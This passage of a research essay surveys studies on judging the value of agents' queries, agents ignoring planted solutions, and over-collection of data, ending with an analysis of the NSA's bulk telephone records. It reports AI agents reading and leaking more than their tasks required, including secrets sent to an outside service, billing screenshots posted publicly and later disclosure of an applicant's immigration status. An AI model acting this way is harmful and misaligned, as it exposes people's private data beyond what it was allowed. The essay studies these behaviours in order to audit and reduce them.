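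Each training label records only what happened after one call, but a predictor that averages over many similar calls approximates their value before they are made, for the reason Frankel and Kamenica give. The approximation counts corrected answers without regard to the stakes, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for a backup check. It also misses delayed benefits, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it would undervalue the passage that gave an agent the name for its next search. A version given only the tool the agent was about to use did nearly as well as the full one, so much of what the predictor learned was about tools in general and not about particular queries.

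Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both outcomes directly by running every task once without a tool and once with the tool required. They distinguish need, when the model does poorly unaided, from utility, the change in score that the tool produces. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, places and other subjects with and without web search. Of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without search, 44% improved with it, while 32% of the 150 that were already good got worse.

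They then trained small networks to predict need and utility from a model's internal activations. For most models, the predictions of need were more accurate than the model's own statements. When only 40% of the subjects could have a search, choosing them by predicted need raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. But the predictors sometimes failed. On difficult arithmetic, the predictor made a Mistral model use a calculator far more often, and the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

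Predicting utility worked much less well than predicting need. Wu and colleagues explain that need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. This is a problem for the judge, because utility is closer than need to the value a query had before it was run.

### A judge that sees only the history

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to evaluate an agent's next step before the agent takes it. The model's input is the task, the available tools, the history, and the agent's proposed action with its reasoning. It labels the step critical if it fills an important gap, exploratory if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible possibility, and noisy if it is likely to make little progress. Ruling out a plausible branch counts as exploratory, even if the query returns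 nothing.

The researchers tested the trained judge on 3,000 steps from web searches, command-line tasks and software engineering. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines the share of each label's steps that the judge finds with the share of its verdicts for that label that are correct, then averages over the three labels. The trained judge scored 70.5%, compared with 59.9% for the best of five general-purpose models. Its lowest score was 60.9%, on web searches.

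| Label | Share of such steps that the judge found | Share of its verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 61.8% | 75.7% |
| Exploratory | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| Noisy | 82.0% | 80.3% |

The exploratory label matters most for discarded information, and the judge assigns it wrongly more often than any other label. But not every disagreement is the judge's mistake, because the labels used as the correct answers came from another language model that had seen how each run continued. A sensible query that returned nothing useful could therefore be labeled noisy. Sun and colleagues note that each label describes one continuation, not the step's value across all possible futures.

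A label also doesn't measure how much a query could have been worth. A judge that predicts the most likely label will tend to call a query noisy if it is unlikely to succeed, even if success would be very valuable, as it was for the technology that Weitzman's firm should develop first.

The judge's verdicts are still useful in practice. When a second component of the same system rewrote the steps the judge had labeled noisy, an agent's score on a difficult web search test rose from 40.9% to 48.1%. Rewriting randomly chosen steps at the same rate raised it only to 44.1%.

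In one run from that test, the agent had to find a headteacher's surname at birth. One source gave Prevett and another gave Robertson. The agent preferred Prevett and proposed a search for that name together with a former pupil's. The judge called the step noisy, and the system instead asked a page-reading tool how the two surnames were related. The page confirmed that Prevett was the birth name. Neither query would have changed the agent's mind, but the replacement could have if the page had given Robertson as the birth name, whereas the original would probably have returned more of the evidence the agent already had.

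A developer reviewing many runs could combine these methods, using a diagram to rule out queries that could never matter and a trained judge to screen the rest. The full calculation is then needed only for queries that are expensive, sensitive or disputed.

### Valuable information that the agent ignored

These estimates don't show whether the agent made good use of the answer. When Guo and colleagues evaluate explanations of a model's predictions, they distinguish the theoretical value of information, which is what an ideal decision-maker could gain from it, from its behavioural value, which is its measured effect on the people who receive it. If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, it may have contained nothing that could improve them, or people may have failed to use it. An answer that leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged is ambiguous in the same way.

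| | The answer changed what the agent did | The answer changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The query could have mattered** | The restore test finds a broken backup, and the agent stops. | The test finds a sound backup and the agent proceeds, or it finds a broken one and the agent proceeds anyway. |
| **The query could not have mattered** | The size check raises an alarm, and the agent stops when it should have gone ahead. | The agent runs a second perfect test and proceeds as planned. |

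The top right cell contains both sensible checks and serious mistakes. To tell them apart, the judge can first estimate and record the query's value, then look at the answer. If the planned action was still best, the answer confirmed the plan. If another action had become best and the agent kept to its plan anyway, it ignored the answer. The query was justified in both cases. In the second, the agent's mistake was failing to act on the answer, so penalizing it for gathering unnecessary information would target the wrong step.

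In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found that agents often make this mistake. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests and recorded how often agents saw a solution and how often they opened or ran it. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email and calendars, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

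| Test | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution or its description | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

In 97.5% of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B saw the AppWorld description of a command that would have solved the task. It used the command in 0.5% of attempts and failed 57%. A deletion test would correctly find that the model did not rely on the description, but that doesn't mean reading the help text was a waste.

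Engländer and colleagues had another model examine the agents' reasoning and found no case where an agent avoided such a command because it looked like a trap. The agents typically continued without mentioning the solution. More reasoning sometimes helped. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used 18% of the solutions it discovered at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. The agents ran on models from 2025, so newer ones may overlook fewer solutions.

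*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap inside three smaller models. The models moved through a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles or shopped on a simulated website. The researchers trained a simple readout to identify the best available action from a model's internal activations. In 34% to 58% of grid positions, the readout identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the readout missed it. On the shopping site, the readout was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases.

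Luo and colleagues fitted the readout to the correct values, so its success shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but the models may not have worked out the best action in a form they could use. However, when the researchers adjusted the activations to favour the better action, one model's average shopping score rose from 0.358 to 0.452, so the information could influence its choices. If an agent's action doesn't change, that is weak evidence that the information was irrelevant, or even that the agent failed to take it in.

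### Keeping the answer from the judge

A judge who knows that the backup was sound will tend to see the restore test as a formality. If the mail archive happened to contain a warning about the backup, the same judge might call copying the archive prudent. These are examples of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. It leads the judge to penalize sensible checks and excuse collecting information that proved useful only by luck.

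The agent's next step often reveals the answer, so hiding only the answer isn't enough. If the agent then looks for an older backup, the restore test evidently failed. Sun and colleagues therefore withheld the answer, all later messages and the final score when they tested their judge. When preparing the judge's training examples, they also rejected explanations that used facts the agent could not yet have known.

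Calculations can introduce the same bias. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better result for each question would have raised the score to 0.94. The researchers present this figure as an upper limit, since nobody could make those choices in advance. Some of the gain may also be luck, because two attempts can differ by chance and picking the better one counts that difference as a gain.

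Estimates from past data have a similar problem when every document is different, because a program can then match each document to the outcome of its own run and make every document look decisive. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping similar documents and checking the estimates on cases they left out of the calculation.

The judge's work is easier if the agent states a plan before each query. Before opening the backup's status file, the agent might write that it will overwrite the database after a clean finish, run the restore test after warnings and stop after a failure, and give the probability of each result. This supplies much of what the judge would otherwise have to guess. If the plan has the same next step for every answer, then by the agent's own account the query can't affect that step, and the agent needs another reason to make the query. The plan also reveals ignored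 answers. If the file records warnings and the agent overwrites the database without a restore test, it has departed from its plan. The agent must record the plan before the answer arrives, because it could tailor a later explanation to what it found.

An agent can invent dangers when it states its plan, but the judge can check the agent's probabilities against many runs, and can replay the run with planted answers to see whether the agent reacts as it said it would. A plan also covers only the answers the agent expects. No agent looking up ordinary commands in AppWorld would have planned for a command that returned the whole solution. The judge should therefore not penalize an agent for abandoning its plan because of an answer it did not expect.

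## Telling a thorough check from mass collection

A query can be valuable even if it collects far more than the agent needs. Suppose the backup program keeps a status file for each of the company's 4,000 backups, most of them copies of employees' laptops. The agent that plans to overwrite the customer database needs only one of these files, which was worth 0.78 before the agent opened it. It can request that file alone or export all 4,000 with a single command. The agent would make the same choices with the export as with the single file, so the export is also worth 0.78.

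The tests based on replaying a run have the same weakness. If a judge deletes the whole export and replays the run, the agent behaves as it would if only the one relevant file were missing. If the judge plants a failure in that file, the agent holds off. If the agent had to state a plan in advance, it could truthfully name a different next step for each possible answer. All these tests treat the export as one answer, so one useful file makes the other 3,999 look useful too.

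### Crediting only the difference

To avoid this mistake, the judge can compare the request with the narrowest available one that would have answered the same question, and credit the broader request only with what it adds:

extra value = value beforehand of the broad request − value beforehand of the narrow request

For the export, this is 0.78 − 0.78 = 0. The agent gets credit for one file, and the other 3,999 are excess. A broader request is justified only if its extra value outweighs its extra drawbacks, including the burden on the people whose records the agent takes.

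The extra value is sometimes above zero. Suppose twelve other backups ran on the same disk as the customer database's, so failures among them would point to a faulty disk. If reading all 13 files raised the value from 0.78 to 0.85, the twelve would add 0.07. The judge would then compare the export with a request for those 13 files, and the remaining 3,987 would still add nothing.

The comparison is between requests the agent could have made, because an agent often can't choose individual records. If the backup program could only export everything, the agent had no narrower request to make and isn't to blame for the excess. It also isn't to blame for the settings and logs that the New South Wales crime statistics system returned, since it hadn't requested them.

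TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer uncovered. An engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The token was in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for human resources and business intelligence systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (named settings that programs can read) and exposed more passwords.

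The assistant needed the token, so a deletion test would probably find that it relied on the file. But an ordinary command could have printed only the line with the token, or passed the token to the program that needed it without showing it to the model, so the rest of the file was excess. The company could also have made over-reading harder by storing the token separately. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, that files usually have no access rules for their parts, so an agent can read the whole of any file it can open.

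### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor often has no reliable probabilities or payoffs, but can still ask five questions about the record of a run. In an invented example, an agent has to choose one of three suppliers for a company's one-year contract. It reads their quotes of $96,000 from A, $100,000 from B and $118,000 from C. It reads references from their customers, which suggest that late deliveries by A would cost the company about $12,000. It searches a sanctions list of firms with which trade is illegal, and none of the three is on it. Then it exports all 9,000 invoices the company has ever received, and recommends B.

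**Which open question did the query address?** If the auditor can't connect a query to something still undecided, the result couldn't have changed the decision. The quotes are about price, the references about reliability, and the sanctions list about whether the contract would be legal. The agent could justify checking old invoices by saying that B has supplied the company before, and that the invoices would show whether B charges what it quotes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B overcharges by 10%. B's expected cost is $102,000, compared with $108,000 for A. If the invoices revealed overcharging, B would cost $110,000, and the agent would save $2,000 by switching to A. The invoices are worth 20% of $2,000, or $400. A query that helps the agent find its way, such as listing the contents of a folder, is an exception. It may not address any particular question yet, but it lets the agent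 make narrower requests later.

**Was a narrower request available?** Only 14 of the 9,000 invoices came from B, and those 14 alone would have been worth the same $400. Before counting the other 8,986 as excess, the auditor should check that the accounting system can filter by supplier and that the agent could have known this. A narrower request can also reveal more to outsiders. To check the sanctions list, the agent could download the whole public list, with thousands of names, or type the three suppliers' names into another company's search page. Downloading the list takes in much more information but doesn't tell anyone which firms the agent's company is considering.

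**Did the agent keep collecting after the choice was settled?** Once nothing the agent could find would change its choice, further reading can't improve it. C's quote was already $10,000 above A's expected cost, so C's references mattered only if A and B might both drop out. The two main exceptions are when the agent has to explain its choice and when the facts may change. If the company's rules require a written reason for rejecting each supplier, C's references are part of the task. And because the facts may change, the agent has good reason to search the sanctions list again on the day of signing.

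**Was the material sensitive in ways unrelated to the question?** The invoices contain bank details, freelancers' home addresses and bills from a clinic that treats employees. None of this is relevant to B's prices, and a leak could harm the people it describes. Collecting thousands of unneeded records about office furniture would be wasteful but much less intrusive. Sometimes, however, the agent needs sensitive material to answer the question. For example, it may need a date of birth to tell a supplier's owner from a sanctioned person with the same name. It should then request only that detail instead of skipping the check.

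**Did effort match the stakes?** The sanctions search found nothing, as most such searches do. But if B had a one in a thousand chance of being on the list, and dealing with a listed firm would lead to $1 million in fines, the search would be worth about $1,000, more than twice as much as the invoices. For a $200 stationery order, reading references could cost more than a bad choice would. High stakes justify more work only on the question they concern, so the size of this contract doesn't make a freelancer's address relevant.

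Based on these answers, most of the run was a thorough check, including the search that found nothing and the 14 invoices from B, even if those invoices showed only correct charges. The export was mass collection, but it was meant to answer a sensible question, so an auditor who stopped after the first question would have approved the export of all 9,000 invoices.

### PrivacyPeek

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares what agents read with what their tasks require. It has 1,182 invented cases in 16 areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support. In each case, an agent receives an ordinary request and eight tools, may take up to six steps, and faces no attempts to trick it.

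Each case has a minimum scope, the smallest set of sources, fields and time periods that lets an agent complete the task correctly. The researchers set and reviewed this scope before any model attempted the case. They included an item only if removing it would prevent correct completion, and they allowed for several equally good routes. They also confirmed that at least one route within the scope worked. The cases cover seven kinds of over-acquisition.

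| What the agent reads unnecessarily | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | A staff roster, when the task concerns one patient |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | A file of passwords, when the task is to find a blood sugar level |
| The same report in another format | 145 | A spreadsheet with raw data, when the user named a text document |
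| Records from outside the period | 138 | A patient's full history, when the user asked for today's readings |
| Extra fields | 218 | A whole patient record, when the task needs two laboratory values |
| A source marked confidential | 163 | A judge's private notes, when the task is to review a case file |
| Evidence for an unneeded inference | 143 | Purchases suggesting pregnancy, when the task needs a loyalty balance |

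In the cases about extra fields, the agent can use the same tool to request the two laboratory values by name or to request everything with an asterisk, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. In every kind of case, the agent fails if an answer it receives contains a listed item from outside the scope, even if it never mentions the item.

All ten agents failed some cases, at rates from 6.8% to 52%. The researchers also tested five of them with an added privacy instruction. The last column comes from a follow-up question the researchers asked after each task.

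| Model | Tasks completed | Read out-of-scope data | Same, with privacy instruction | Disclosed a sensitive fact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | not tested | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | not tested | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.0% | 21.1% | not tested | 33.9% |
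| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | not tested | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | not tested | 57.5% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones have since appeared, and they may behave differently.

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.818. Failed tasks explain little of the difference between models. An agent that refuses a task or gives up early has little chance to over-read, but when Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the rates rose by at most 3.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and read out-of-scope data about two-fifths as often, so a competent agent doesn't have to over-read as much. The correlation covers only ten models from four families,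 so it may also reflect how each developer trains its models.

The privacy instruction prohibited the agent from exposing personal data without authorisation, listed protected categories such as health and financial records, and required it to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person. It reduced the out-of-scope rate by 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points, but the rate stayed above half its original level for every model. Some of the reduction may have come from agents refusing tasks. Simpler instructions reduced it less. On Llama-3.3-70B, a reminder to think about privacy before answering lowered the rate from 29.4% to 22.9%, while the full instruction lowered it to 16.8%.

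For the follow-up question, the researchers disabled the agent's tools and asked about a particular sensitive fact. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to check the status of one customer's loan application. Its search also returned an unrelated applicant's record, and the agent left that person out of its answer. When the researchers then asked whether any applicant had an unclear immigration status, the agent gave the person's name and status.

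An agent can disclose a fact without having read it out of scope, for example by guessing or by inferring it from permitted records, so over-reading can't explain all of the disclosures in the last column. But agents that had read out-of-scope data disclosed the sensitive fact in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 27% when the researchers had detected no such reading. Discarded information therefore often remains available to anyone who can question the agent later. In 29% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 read out-of-scope data, left the sensitive fact out of its answer and then disclosed it when asked.

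The out-of-scope rates are a limited measure of mass collection. The researchers designed every case to offer something unnecessary, so the rates don't show how often agents over-read in ordinary use. An agent also fails a case whether it reads one extra address or exports a thousand. The minimum scope leaves out information that is useful only for confirmation. By that standard the restore test is unnecessary, since an agent with a sound backup can overwrite the database correctly without it. In one case, a user asks for a scholarship report, and a spreadsheet with the same name contains details of a student's psychiatric treatment. The benchmark would count it as over-reading if a careful assistant opened the spreadsheet to verify the report, as it might.

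Zhang and colleagues recommend that whoever is responsible for a real workflow set its scope with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field, rather than treat the paper's scopes as universal rules. They also recommend that a person decide unclear cases. The agent shouldn't set the scope, because it could define it to include anything it reads.

### What agents read and what they send

PrivacyPeek mainly measures what enters an agent's context, while other studies measure what leaves it. An agent can read a whole medical record without sending any of it, and an agent that reads nothing extra can still send too much of what its user said.

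*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) also studied what agents read. In each of 55 tasks, an agent needed one missing fact, such as the terminal where a passenger will arrive. It could get the same fact by asking the user, consulting a public source or opening a confidential account. Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of successful runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45%, even though the public source still had the answer. The increase was largest for gpt-oss-120b, from 10% to 42%, because it had usually asked the user when it could.

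An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average only from 30% to 29%. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it to 23%, and the two together lowered it to 15%. An agent may therefore need to be told both to choose a less intrusive source and which sources are less intrusive.

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) studied what agents send to outside tools. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, all now old models, 20 everyday requests containing personal information. One user wanted the weather near an oncologist's office at a named cancer hospital. The agent sent the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the city would have been enough. Between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data, and 36% to 76% still did when the models had privacy instructions. Li and Xu also built software that rewrites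 each call before it is sent, such as by replacing an address with a city. In live tests, it reduced their measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the calls remained valid.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, looked for unnecessary data passing from one tool to another, as when an agent reads a transaction record to email a payment date and includes the card number. They define the excess as

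excess sent = (data sent − (data needed ∪ data the user meant to send)) ∩ data retrieved

where the minus sign means removing items from the set. Data that the user meant to send is not excess, even if the recipient doesn't need it. In an environment built from 6,675 real tools, they found excess in 57% of possible chains of tool calls, and 65% of the transmitted fields were excess. The first figure counts possible chains, not how often people use them.

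An agent can cause harm by sending out information even when it needed to read that information. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), developers asked agents to prove that changes to a user interface worked. The agents couldn't attach images to a code review from the command line, so some posted screenshots in public repositories. The images included customer billing records.

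An unused-information penalty applies to what an agent reads, so it wouldn't prevent this leak, and limits on sending would do little about an agent that reads an entire archive but shares none of it. Reading also involves sending when the agent's model runs on another company's computers, because that company receives whatever the agent reads. The coding assistant sent the configuration file to an outside service ten times this way, without composing a message.

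### Tasks that need wide reading

Some tasks require the kind of export that was excessive for choosing a supplier. Suppose an agent has to find duplicate payments, and two of the company's 9,000 invoices are for the same delivery. If the agent reads a random tenth, it has about a 1% chance of seeing both. To be sure of finding the pair, it has to compare all 9,000. But it needs only the supplier, date, invoice number and amount from each, so the audit doesn't justify reading bank details or descriptions of medical treatment.

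Fault-finding is harder to limit because nobody knows at the start where the fault is. *ContextBench* (2026) shows why a scope set in advance can be unfair to an agent searching for a fault. For each of its 1,136 software problems, experienced developers started from the finished repair and traced the code needed to produce it. The result hardly depended on which repair they used. For 82 problems with two different working repairs, the sets of needed code were on average 95% similar. The minimum scope was therefore well defined, but the developers could identify it only because they had the solution.

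| Model | Needed lines that the agent found | Retrieved lines that were needed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 40% |

The two models that retrieved the larger share of unneeded lines also found more of the needed ones and solved more problems. Judging by precision alone would have favored Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the fewest. But reading widely isn't enough to solve more problems, since GPT-5 found slightly more of the needed code than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and solved fewer. Four models are also too few to separate the effect of reading widely from that of general ability.

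Narrow requests can cost more. Devstral 2 retrieved about 12 lines at a time over 22 steps and cost 91 cents per problem, while GPT-5 retrieved about 119 lines at a time over six steps and cost 45 cents. Prices differ between models, but *ContextBench* attributes Devstral's higher cost to its larger number of retrieval steps. Reading a whole file can be sensible when it contains no private information.

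An agent may no longer need to read widely once it has found the right files. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gave a model the correct files from the start and varied how much of them it saw. A compressed version less than a third as long worked as well as the whole files. An auditor can therefore allow wide reading while an agent is looking for a fault and expect narrower reading while it makes the repair.

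*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how to give agents minimal access when their data needs are initially unknown. A partial answer is to let an agent widen its search in stages, and to judge each stage by what the agent knew at the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines excessive tool use in a similar way, counting the choice of a more powerful tool as excessive if a less powerful one would be sufficient and the agent hasn't yet ruled it out. In the duplicate payment task, an agent could begin with invoices for similar amounts and widen the search if it finds nothing. This takes longer, and an agent that stops too early may miss the fault.

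### Excess and motive

An agent may read too much without trying to accumulate information. Its tool may return whole records by default, or it may not know that it can make a narrower request. Extra reading could also result from training that never discouraged it, or from an obstacle in the agent's way.

Yang and colleagues tested how agents respond when narrow tools fail. In 544 scenarios, an agent could choose among three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too soon, meaning before they had tried all three narrow ones, in fewer than 10% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 65%. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in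 35. The researchers count all 53 choices as excessive, but after two failures an agent could reasonably suspect that the third narrow tool would fail too.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and told the agents how much access each tool had. This reduced the selection of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant details in the same format didn't, so some of the excess came from missing information about the tools. But on most models, the information mainly delayed the switch to broader tools until the agent had tried the narrow ones.

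In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when a web form asked for something the user hadn't provided, agents often searched sources they had no permission to use. Removing that field from the form reduced unauthorised disclosure by more than half.

These causes call for different remedies, such as clearer labels, more reliable tools or permission to leave a field blank. It would be better evidence of a motive if an agent kept choosing the broad request when it knew that a narrow one worked, or if it hid its copies and kept them after the task was finished. By contrast, when the coding assistant recognised that it had leaked secrets, it said so and recommended replacing the credentials. The supplier run contains no evidence of motive either way, but an auditor can still count 8,986 invoices as excess.

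## Whether collecting or keeping information counts by itself

The agent exported 9,000 invoices while choosing a supplier, and 8,986 of them could not help it choose. Suppose the agent ignored those, and its software erased the copy a minute after the agent recommended supplier B. On one view, nothing is left to count against the agent, because information that nobody acts on or keeps harms no one. On the opposite view, use is the wrong test, because obtaining the invoices already exposed the people named in them and gave whoever held them new options.

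An agent that exports private records must answer for the risk of a leak even if none happens, just as an agent that tests a backup deserves credit for checking even if the backup is sound. The first view is right that the company treated no employee differently because of a clinic bill nobody read, and that no copy survives for anyone to misuse, but these facts show only how the export turned out.

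That risk depends mostly on how long the agent keeps the export. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an intruder reads the agent's workspace, and a leak of the invoices would cost the people in them $500,000. The expected cost of holding the export is then about $18,000 for a year, $50 for a day, and about 3 cents for a minute. So the first view is nearly right about copies that actually disappear at once.

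The option to use information later is harder to evaluate. An employer that keeps clinic bills could consult them before the next round of dismissals, even if it has no such plan today. Employees who suspect this may avoid the clinic, even if no one ever looks at the bills. Because this effect depends on what employees believe, a single secret copy wouldn't cause it, but a known practice of copying bills could.

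### Collecting a nation's telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk from 2001 to 2015. Defenders of the programme relied heavily on the argument that the records ruled out possibilities. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency with access to classified files, examined the programme after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013.

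Some telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their calling records every day, under court orders renewed about every 90 days. Each record showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not the callers' names or what anyone said. Most of the calls were within the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years.

Analysts could search only from a "seed", a telephone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with a terrorist organisation. The search returned the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 contacts, as the Board assumed for illustration, one seed leads to 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and more than 400,000 at the third. With about 300 seeds, as in 2012, analysts could have had access to the complete calling records of about 1.5 million numbers.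 Real contacts overlap, so the true totals would be lower for the same number of contacts per person.

Even so, no person ever saw the vast majority of the records the NSA collected. Almost all of them were discarded information, and after five years the NSA had to delete those that no search had returned.

### What the records ruled out

After the disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The Board sorted the 12 by how the records had helped, counting some more than once.

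| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Negative reporting: showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Triage: ranking leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

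The Board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The details it added mostly duplicated what investigators already had. In 2009, for example, the NSA intercepted emails that revealed a plot to bomb the New York subway. The telephone records later revealed a previously unknown number belonging to one of the conspirators, but the FBI already knew about him and his connection to the plot.

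The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the records linked his number indirectly to one in Somalia that the NSA was tracking, and the FBI reopened an old investigation of him. In 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the Somali group Al Shabaab, but not of planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations.

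Negative reporting, like the empty reads in the search for a faulty file, helps by ruling things out. If a suspect abroad has called nobody in the United States, investigators can turn to other leads. The Board accepted that this "peace of mind" had value, especially when time was short, but doubted that it could justify collecting everyone's records, since it helped only where there was no threat. That objection is inadequate by itself, because a restore test also usually finds no danger and is still worth running.

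A better objection is that finding nothing in the telephone records did not rule out contact between suspects. The NSA received records only from certain companies, and suspects can communicate in other ways. The subway plotter had emailed an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, so a search for the courier's telephone contacts might have found nothing while the plot was under way.

To find out whether a known foreign number had US contacts, investigators could also have asked the telephone companies for only the calls to and from that number. This could take days or longer, usually revealed only direct contacts, and might miss older calls, because companies had to keep records for only 18 months. Bulk collection should therefore get credit only for being faster and for finding more older calls and indirect contacts. The Board found no concrete results that depended on any of these advantages, including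 in the four triage cases, where the NSA passed on numbers quickly but none helped disrupt an attack.

The same comparison weakens the most prominent example used to defend the programme. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a future hijacker without knowing that he was calling from San Diego. Officials argued that bulk records would have revealed his location. But the NSA knew the safe house's number, and the Board pointed out that the government could have asked US companies who was calling it.

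### The case for keeping the programme

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against ending the programme. In separate statements in the Board's report, both rejected the idea that a preventive programme must already have stopped an attack to be worth keeping. Brand thought the main benefit was having the records available immediately in an emergency. Cook thought that confirming other intelligence and ruling out leads were valuable in themselves, and that triage could also protect privacy by directing attention to the people most likely to be dangerous.

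Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in. This argument is about the programme's expected value, so a few uneventful years can't refute it. If the programme had a 1 in 30 chance each year of proving decisive, there would be a 79% chance of seeing no such case in seven years. But the Board noted that there had been attempted attacks on the New York subway, a Christmas Day flight and Times Square, and the programme gave no warning of them. If it had an even chance of detecting each, it would have missed all three only one time in eight.

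The majority saw some value in being able to search the records. It wrote that the chance of future insights might be enough to justify the programme if the loss of privacy were minor. Medine, the Board's chairman, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that the programme's drawbacks outweighed its modest contribution.

The Board identified several harms that arise before anyone looks at a record. The government could later change who may search the records and why, and other agencies were reportedly already asking for NSA data for purposes as remote as copyright enforcement. The NSA could also fail to follow existing rules, and a court concluded in 2009 that it had never adequately designed its systems to do so. People could not know whether anyone was examining their calls, and groups as different as Greenpeace and the National Rifle Association told courts that this made confidential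 contact with supporters harder. Much of this evidence came from opponents of the programme in lawsuits, and the Board acknowledged that it could not measure the effect.

Cook objected that the majority saw no real difference between collecting information and looking at it, although people had looked at the information of less than 0.0001% of individuals. The objection is partly fair, since reading someone's records is worse than storing them. Cook also asked how much the programme could add to the intrusion if, as the majority believed, other tools could do the same work. It added to the intrusion by collecting the records of everyone a narrower request would have left out.

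The two sides disagreed less about storage than their votes suggest. Brand granted that holding so much data created at least a risk of serious intrusion. Both dissenters supported cutting the storage period from five years to three and following contacts for two steps instead of three. All five members therefore saw drawbacks in how much data the NSA kept and for how long, even if nobody used the data.

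Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA FREEDOM Act, passed in June 2015 and effective that November. The companies kept their own records, and the NSA had to ask them for records within two steps of a specific number that a court had approved. The majority's conclusion about the original programme doesn't apply directly to a company's agent, because it was based partly on the government's power to prosecute the people whose records it holds. But an employer or insurer also has power over people, and an unread archive it keeps has some of the same effects.

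### When collection begins

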